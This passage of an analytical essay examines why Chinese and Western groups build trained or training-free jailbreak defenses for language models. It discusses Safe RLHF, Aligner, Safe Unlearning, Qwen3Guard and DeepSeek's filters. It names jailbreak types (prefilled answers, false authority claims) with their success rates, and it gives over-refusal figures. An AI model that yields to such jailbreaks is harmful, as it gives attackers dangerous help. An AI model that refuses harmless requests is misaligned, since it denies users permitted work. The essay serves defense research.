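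Reviewers' requests can also favor some methods over others. If a reviewer asks for results on more models, a group with a safety prompt can respond more easily because it can add a model without retraining anything. This matters most near the end of review, when authors have little time to respond. AAAI's feedback window for 2027 lasts a week.

Reviewers who want low overhead favor methods like CircuitBreaker, which are applied during training, over slow ones like RAIN. Handwritten safety prompts are hard to present as new because so many already exist. The need for novelty may push researchers toward elaborate decoding-time methods, which are training-free but not quick. If reviewers ask for tests against attackers who know about the defense, this adds weeks of work whether or not the defense requires training.

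The evidence on how the field measures success is better. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks, and report that 20 of them use only attack success rate to evaluate attacks, though their comparison table appears to show 18. They warn that researchers can game such narrow metrics.

The same table has columns for how each work judges defenses. By a count of those columns, 14 of the 28 works measure how well defenses block attacks, and nine compare models of different sizes. Only five check whether the defended model stays useful, and five measure the defense's overhead.

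An invented example shows how this could favor cheap methods.

| Measure | Handwritten prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, with reused attacks | 8% | 6% |
| Attack success, with attacks rebuilt against the defense | 45% | 20% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 30% | 4% |

The fine-tuned model is clearly better. But a paper that reported only the top row would make the two defenses look equal, and the prompt would seem the better choice because it took a day to write. With 100 attack prompts, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 2,500 prompts per defense.

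Testing on small models can add to the effect. A researcher who tried Self-Reminder only on Llama 3, where it did very well, would see little reason to train anything. But fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, so accepting tests on 7-billion-parameter models gives trained methods an advantage as well.

A narrow metric favors crude defenses whether or not they require training, but a crude prompt takes less work than a crude fine-tune. Not reporting overhead favors training-free methods in particular, because overhead is the main weakness of defenses that run while the model answers.

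These 28 works are also only indirect evidence of what reviewers of defense papers expect. The figure of 20 concerns how benchmarks and surveys judge attacks, and a reviewer can ask for more than a benchmark measures. RAIN, Root Defense Strategies, JBShield and TERM all report some effect on ordinary performance as well as on attacks, so the researchers evidently didn't expect attack results alone to satisfy reviewers. RAIN and TERM have weaker evidence on attacks, since neither was tested against attackers who knew about the defense.

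Reviewers accepted RAIN anyway, perhaps more because of their workload than their taste in methods. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one per submission. If each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has about four papers, usually on top of a full-time job. Few will rerun an attack to check whether a defense stops it. Many published defenses, both trained and training-free, have since failed under stronger testing.

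### The same reviewers in every country

A serious objection to this explanation is that American and European academics submit to the same conferences, with the same deadlines and the same pool of reviewers. Most of these conferences don't tell reviewers who wrote a paper. If reviewers liked training-free defenses or let weak tests through, researchers in Pennsylvania would benefit as much as researchers in Wuhan. Reviewers and deadlines might help explain why universities in general publish training-free defenses, but they can't explain a difference between countries.

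Chinese-language journals are a partial exception. USTC counts several of them as class B, and few Western researchers submit to them. If their reviewers were unusually fond of safety prompts, Chinese researchers would publish more papers on them. But the Chinese defenses that people usually cite appeared at international conferences and in international journals, so such a preference could affect only the less visible part of the literature.

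Research on language models as a whole doesn't support the popular picture of a Chinese preference for working on prompts. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, sorted papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024 by country and topic. The United States published the most every year and China came second. Both worked heavily on adapting models efficiently and improving their reasoning, among other topics, but the United States put more emphasis on prompting, and China on models that combine images and text. These topics cover far more than safety, and a language model did much of the sorting, so the result is only suggestive.

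That leaves China's career rules as the only part of this explanation that could produce a national difference. American doctoral programs rarely have a formal publication quota, though their students know that employers will look at their publications. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, while a Chinese student with a master's degree may have three or four. A shorter program with a fixed quota should make students more cautious about projects that could fail after a year.

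Master's students may matter even more. They have two or three years, partly spent on courses, and at universities like USTC they usually need a paper, unlike most American master's students. China therefore has a large group of beginners who need one modest publication soon, and a prompt-level defense tested on a 7-billion-parameter model is close to an ideal first project. USTC accepts master's papers from a wide range of indexed journals and conferences, so many such papers could exist without appearing in a survey of leading defenses.

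If this version of the explanation is right, training-free defenses should be more common in papers whose first author was a master's student than in papers by doctoral students or staff, in China and elsewhere. British universities, where doctorates are also short, should publish relatively more of them than American universities do. If quotas matter, the training-free share at USTC should be higher among students under the 2026 rules than among those who needed only one class A paper.

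The only relevant figures so far come from the earlier count of 20 defenses, which could easily miss many minor papers by students rushing to publish. But the count contains no evidence that China's quotas have pushed its better-known researchers away from defenses that require training.

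## Chinese groups that do train defenses, and what sets them apart

In the earlier count of 20 defenses, three of the five from mainland Chinese universities involve training: Safe RLHF and Aligner from Peking University, and Safe Unlearning from Tsinghua University. All three were developed under the same export controls, closed models and conference deadlines that other Chinese researchers faced. If those pressures keep most groups from training defenses, these three projects must have had some advantage. Safe RLHF had money for human labelers and Aligner had the resulting dataset, but Safe Unlearning seems to have had nothing unusual.

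### Safe RLHF and its 70 annotators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people normally choose the better of two answers. That choice is awkward when one answer clearly explains how to commit a crime and the other politely refuses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

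The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a "cost model", which gives harmful answers positive scores, on the safety judgments. It then trained the language model to solve

minimize over θ, maximize over λ ≥ 0: −R(θ) + λ · C(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, R is the average reward, and C is how far the average cost exceeds a chosen limit. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm, and it changes as training goes on:

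ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · C

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. An average cost 5 above the limit would raise λ to about 1.05 in one update, and an average cost 5 below it would lower λ to about 0.95. Training therefore puts less weight on harmlessness once the answers are safe enough, which should limit over-refusal. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, and none balanced the two goals as well.

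After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight chat model, gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the prompts in the researchers' evaluation set, down from 53%. The set included some of the researchers' own attacks but was mostly ordinary harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to strong jailbreaks.

The labels were probably the largest expense. A data firm tested about 200 candidates, and 70 passed. They were paid an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. If all 70 worked eight-hour days for 21 days, their wages would come to roughly $83,000 to $107,000, compared with about $200 for the most expensive training run in the earlier estimates. Dai and colleagues don't give the actual duration or total, but they call the financial costs "substantial".

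The group could reuse this work. *BeaverTails* (2023) supplied the labeling scheme, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) added another preference dataset, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the training method to models that handle images. Counting Safe RLHF and Aligner, the group published five related papers in about 20 months. Collecting labels is slow, but a group that already has them can publish trained defenses fairly quickly.

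### Aligner and closed models

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained their model for correcting answers by minimizing the average of

−log μ(c | a, x)

where x is a question, a is the original answer, c is a corrected answer, and μ is the probability that Aligner gives to the correction. They first trained it on examples where the two answers were identical, so that it would learn to leave good answers alone, and then on real corrections.

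The dataset had about 50,000 examples built from 27,000 questions. Open-weight models wrote the original answers, and GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised them. Across 11 models, the 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness scores by an average of 24%. The reported gain in helpfulness is 69% in the abstract but 22% in the results. The 22% figure is more relevant to a defense because it appears to average helpfulness on two sets of safety questions, while the 69% figure appears to average tests of empathy and reasoning.

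Aligner counts against the explanation that researchers choose training-free defenses because they can't train closed models. It is a separately trained model that needs only text from the model it corrects, and Ji and colleagues used it on GPT-4 and Claude 2 without access to their weights.

Aligner also weakens the argument that Chinese groups choose training-free defenses because they lack compute, since a group short of chips can train a smaller model instead. Training Aligner takes the same resources whether it corrects a small model or a very large one. Ji and colleagues estimate that direct preference optimization on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 11 times as many resources as training their 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and reinforcement learning about 22 times as many.

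Ji and colleagues acknowledge, however, that running an extra model on top of the original adds computation at the moment of use.

### Safe Unlearning on three GPUs

Safe Unlearning gives the clearest evidence about chips. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary conversations. Each run took about two hours on three A100s. Those six GPU-hours would cost less than $10 at the rental price used earlier.

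Unlearning is meant to make a model less able to produce harmful text, instead of only teaching it to recognize harmful requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that different jailbreaks look very different in a model's activations, but the harmful answers they produce look alike. Training a model not to give those answers should therefore work on more kinds of attack than training it to recognize the requests.

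The training loss has three parts. One teaches the model to refuse, one preserves its answers to ordinary questions, and one makes harmful answers less likely. With the strength setting β at 1, chosen here for simplicity, the third part reduces to

L = log(1 + r)

where r is the new probability of a harmful answer divided by its original probability. At the start, r is 1 and the loss is 0.69. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely, the loss is only 0.01, so training stops pushing on text the model has mostly unlearned.

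The other two parts also matter. Without the first, the models produced repetitive nonsense in response to harmful requests. Without the second, Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for 100 harmful questions that weren't in the training data.

| Attack | No safety training added | Trained on refusals | Safe Unlearning |
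|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | 68% | 54% | 1% |
| Genetic search | 91% | 78% | 1% |
| Gradient-based search | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Prefilled answers | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The first column may exaggerate the model's original weakness, because the team had fine-tuned that version on harmless conversations, which can weaken safety training. Even so, Safe Unlearning did far better than training on refusals to the same requests. The genetic, gradient-based and model-written attacks adapted to the defended model, which made the test fairly strict.

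Safe Unlearning causes over-refusal, raising the number of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that Llama 3.1 refused from 10 to 74. With CircuitBreaker, the American method, the model refused only 13 and blocked attacks about as well in the same tests. Safe Unlearning was also less effective against requests with no fixed set of instructions to unlearn, such as writing a persuasive article full of falsehoods.

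Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite "limited resources" as the reason they left further attacks and models for later. The shortage seems to have limited how much they tested, but it didn't keep them from training. They applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is larger than the models in most of the training-free papers.

Four of the researchers had also developed goal prioritization, whose prompting form is training-free. Two helped develop DRO, which optimizes a safety prompt without changing model weights. The same people produced both kinds of defense in largely the same conditions, so their choice of method probably depended more on the idea they wanted to test than on the resources they had.

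South China University of Technology produced Eraser, an earlier unlearning defense. *JPU* (2026) compares a newer method with Eraser, Safe Unlearning and a third unlearning defense, using a collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts made with six methods. It reports that attacks succeeded less often against the newer method than against the older defenses in nearly all its tests. Attack success rates against Safe Unlearning ranged from under 1% to about 16%. *JPU* shows that trained defenses remained an active subject in 2026, but its institutions are unconfirmed, so it doesn't count as a Chinese case in the comparisons below.

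### ShieldLM, SafeWork-R1 and Qwen3Guard

The count of 20 defenses omits several important Chinese trained systems. (The details of the three below come from general knowledge and are provisional.)

ShieldLM, released by a Tsinghua-led team in 2024, is a guard classifier for Chinese and English. Its developers fine-tuned it on 14,387 labeled question-answer pairs. Users can give it rules about what to allow, and it explains each judgment. The developers report that it outperformed other safety detectors on four test sets. The project did on a small scale what large companies do, and it mainly required labeled data.

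SafeWork-R1, which Shanghai AI Laboratory announced in July 2025, is much larger. The state-backed laboratory started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles text and images, then trained it in several stages using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on safety, values and knowledge. The laboratory reported an average improvement of about 47% on safety benchmarks, without a loss of general ability. The training aims to improve safety and reasoning together, so SafeWork-R1 isn't purely a jailbreak defense. Few university groups could repeat it, since even ordinary full fine-tuning at this size needs more than a dozen 80-gigabyte GPUs.

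Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It covers 119 languages and dialects and was trained on roughly 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses, a dataset about 80 times the size of ShieldLM's. One version labels complete text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a category for content that different services may reasonably treat differently. Another checks an answer token by token as the model writes it, as Anthropic's output classifier does.

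| Work | What the team trained | Training data | What the team had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | A 7-billion-parameter chat model | Judgments from 70 annotators | Money for labels |
| Aligner | A separate model that corrects answers | 50,000 corrections | Existing datasets and access to GPT-4 |
| Safe Unlearning | Chat models, mostly 7 or 8 billion parameters | 100 harmful requests and 1,000 conversations | Three A100s for each run |
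| ShieldLM | A guard classifier | 14,387 labeled pairs | A labeled bilingual dataset |
| SafeWork-R1 | A 72-billion-parameter model | Several sets for different stages | Chips and a large staff |
| Qwen3Guard | A family of guard classifiers | About 1.19 million labeled texts | A widely used model to protect |

Company partners don't seem to be why some Chinese university teams train defenses. The papers on Safe RLHF, Aligner and Safe Unlearning, which all train defenses, list only university affiliations. Self-Reminder, RAIN, Root Defense Strategies and TERM are training-free, and each had at least one co-author at a company. However, title pages don't show informal funding or shared equipment.

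These cases also don't show how common such advantages are, because Peking University and Tsinghua are among the richest universities in China. An equally well-funded group may still have chosen a safety prompt.

### The deployment explanation

The remaining explanation is that companies have products to protect. A company that runs a chat service has to deal with harmful answers, users angry that it refused harmless questions, and attackers who keep changing their methods. It also pays for any extra computation on every request. Training a small, accurate filter can therefore be worthwhile for such a company in any country, whereas a university can stop working on a defense once its paper is finished.

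This explanation predicts that companies will train safeguards for the models they serve, and a stronger version adds that groups without a product mostly won't. Safe RLHF, Aligner and Safe Unlearning are evidence against the stronger version, because they all came from university groups that weren't protecting a public chat service of their own.

The weaker form fits the companies in both countries, but that is little evidence for it, because nearly every company that releases a chat model gives it some safety training. A stricter prediction is that companies will maintain separate filters, update them as attacks change, and work hardest on the harms someone holds them responsible for.

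### What Chinese rules require

China's rules give companies a strong reason to filter. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further model training, and report it.

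A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 makes the duties more concrete:

- Providers need a list of at least 10,000 keywords and classification models that cover 31 kinds of risk.
- They need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it receives in a test.
- They need another 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those it receives.

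(This account of the rules also relies on general knowledge. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.)

The limit on refusals rules out the simplest defense, refusing anything that sounds sensitive. If a test had 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer, the model would have to refuse at least 285 of the first group and at most 15 of the second. A safety prompt that makes the model refuse many questions it should answer might well fail.

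But the document doesn't appear to set a minimum number of jailbreaks for these tests, so a model could pass by refusing direct questions and still answer them when someone disguises them. The 31 risks also include a good deal of political content, so a company could spend heavily on compliance without getting much better at blocking requests about biological weapons, for example.

### Alibaba's layers of screening

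According to *AI Safety in China*, Alibaba says it uses supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, with data tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. It also has a platform for practicing attacks and defenses, and a tool that automatically generates attacks, including multi-turn and multilingual ones.

When a user asks a common sensitive question, the system can return an answer that Alibaba approved in advance. If there is none, it screens both the question and the model's response. Alibaba says it improved on Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that screens prompts, by reducing false alarms.

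This fits the deployment explanation well, since Alibaba trains both the models it serves and their filters, much as American companies do. Concordia AI notes that the safeguards mostly concern compliance with Chinese rules and that Alibaba's report doesn't discuss catastrophic risks. The approved answers also show that companies use training-free methods when those are good enough.

Alibaba's account doesn't show how well any of this works. Qwen3Guard is public and researchers can test it, but the filters on Alibaba's own services may be different.

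### DeepSeek's filters and their limits

DeepSeek fits the explanation less neatly. The safety material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025 describes reinforcement learning for safety and a separate filter for its own service. The filter first searches a conversation for keywords. If it finds any, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt asking whether the answer should be withdrawn. (This description, too, comes from general knowledge.)

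By this account, DeepSeek trained its main model but protected a popular service with a training-free filter. The filter's two stages, a keyword list and a prompted DeepSeek-V3, required no training beyond what the model already had. OpenAI and Anthropic also use two-stage filters, but they trained their classifiers.

DeepSeek's later model was very easy to jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism in *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI evaluation from May. The model refused every direct request, but three types of jailbreak succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area.

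| Attack type | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

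DeepSeek refused all direct requests but failed almost completely against disguised ones, which is what one would expect from a company that prepared for tests of direct questions. That doesn't prove that Chinese rules caused the weakness. DeepSeek may have had other priorities, and the rules don't prevent a company from training against jailbreaks.

An earlier Chinese evaluation was much more favorable. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, ranked 18 models across 20 areas of safety. Claude models ranked safest, and the DeepSeek and GPT families matched them or came close. A separate comparison in the paper used five jailbreak methods.

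The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tong and colleagues tested earlier DeepSeek models, including V3.2, and their ranking combines many subjects, from privacy to environmental risk. A model can rank well on average and still have a weakness that one widely shared prompt exploits. The FAR.AI jailbreak was originally made for V3.2, so that model probably had such a weakness.

Struppek and colleagues tested the model through DeepSeek's official developer interface, not its consumer app, which may have additional filters. The authority attack also required control of the system prompt, and the prefilled answer required control of the start of the response. App users normally control neither, but the public jailbreak needed only an ordinary message.

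People can also download DeepSeek's weights and run the model without a filter, as they can with Meta's Llama models. Deploying a model may lead a company to add safeguards, but those safeguards may be weak or may not protect every version of the model.

### Filters that companies don't publish

Published research could easily understate how many filters Chinese companies train. A company has little reason to show attackers how its filter works, and publishing a list of blocked political topics could be embarrassing or legally sensitive. Large Chinese platforms also had systems for screening users' posts long before chatbots became popular, and could adapt those systems without publishing a paper.

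If so, the contrast between Chinese university papers and Western company papers partly reflects what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic published detailed accounts of its classifiers, while a Chinese company might train a similar system and describe it in one sentence. But we can't assume that unpublished filters exist just because they would support this explanation. Qwen3Guard and Alibaba's report show that one Chinese company trains filters, but DeepSeek's disclosed filter is a counterexample.

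### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | Whether these cases fit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Groups with few chips avoid training | Poor fit for small models, since Safe Unlearning took six GPU-hours. Good fit for SafeWork-R1 |
| Closed access | Groups that want to protect closed models avoid training | Poor fit. Aligner is trained and works on GPT-4 |
| Publication speed | Groups avoid methods that need slow data collection | Mixed. Safe RLHF needed many labels, but the group reused its data and methods. Safe Unlearning needed little data |
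| Reviewers | Trained defenses from universities have trouble getting accepted | No sign of it, but rejected papers are missing |
| Deployment | Companies train safeguards, and groups without products mostly don't | The first part fits. The university cases contradict the second |

Access to chips is most useful for explaining differences in scale. It helps explain why a state-backed laboratory trained a 72-billion-parameter model while universities mostly worked on much smaller ones. Deployment is most useful for explaining why Alibaba combines several layers of defense and covers 119 languages, which a university would rarely need to do for a paper.

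Neither explains why one university group fine-tunes a small model while another writes a safety prompt. Labeled data and researchers' interests seem at least as important, but the six systems were chosen because they were trained, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

Several predictions remain untested because the data are missing. To test the compute explanation properly, researchers would need to know what hardware each group had when it chose its method, including groups that never published. To test the speed explanation, they would need start dates and records of abandoned projects. To test the reviewer explanation, they would need to compare accepted and rejected defense papers.

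If the deployment explanation is right, university groups should train more of their defenses after they begin protecting a real service. Testing this would require following the same groups over time, because groups with products may also have more money than groups without them. Chinese companies should also have updated their filters as new jailbreaks appeared, but their records of those updates are private.

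Outsiders could test part of this without a company's help by sending the same attacks to DeepSeek's consumer app, its developer interface and a downloaded copy of the same model. If the app blocked far more attacks than the downloaded copy, the difference would probably come from filters DeepSeek added to its service. The test wouldn't show whether DeepSeek had trained those filters or built them from keywords and prompts.
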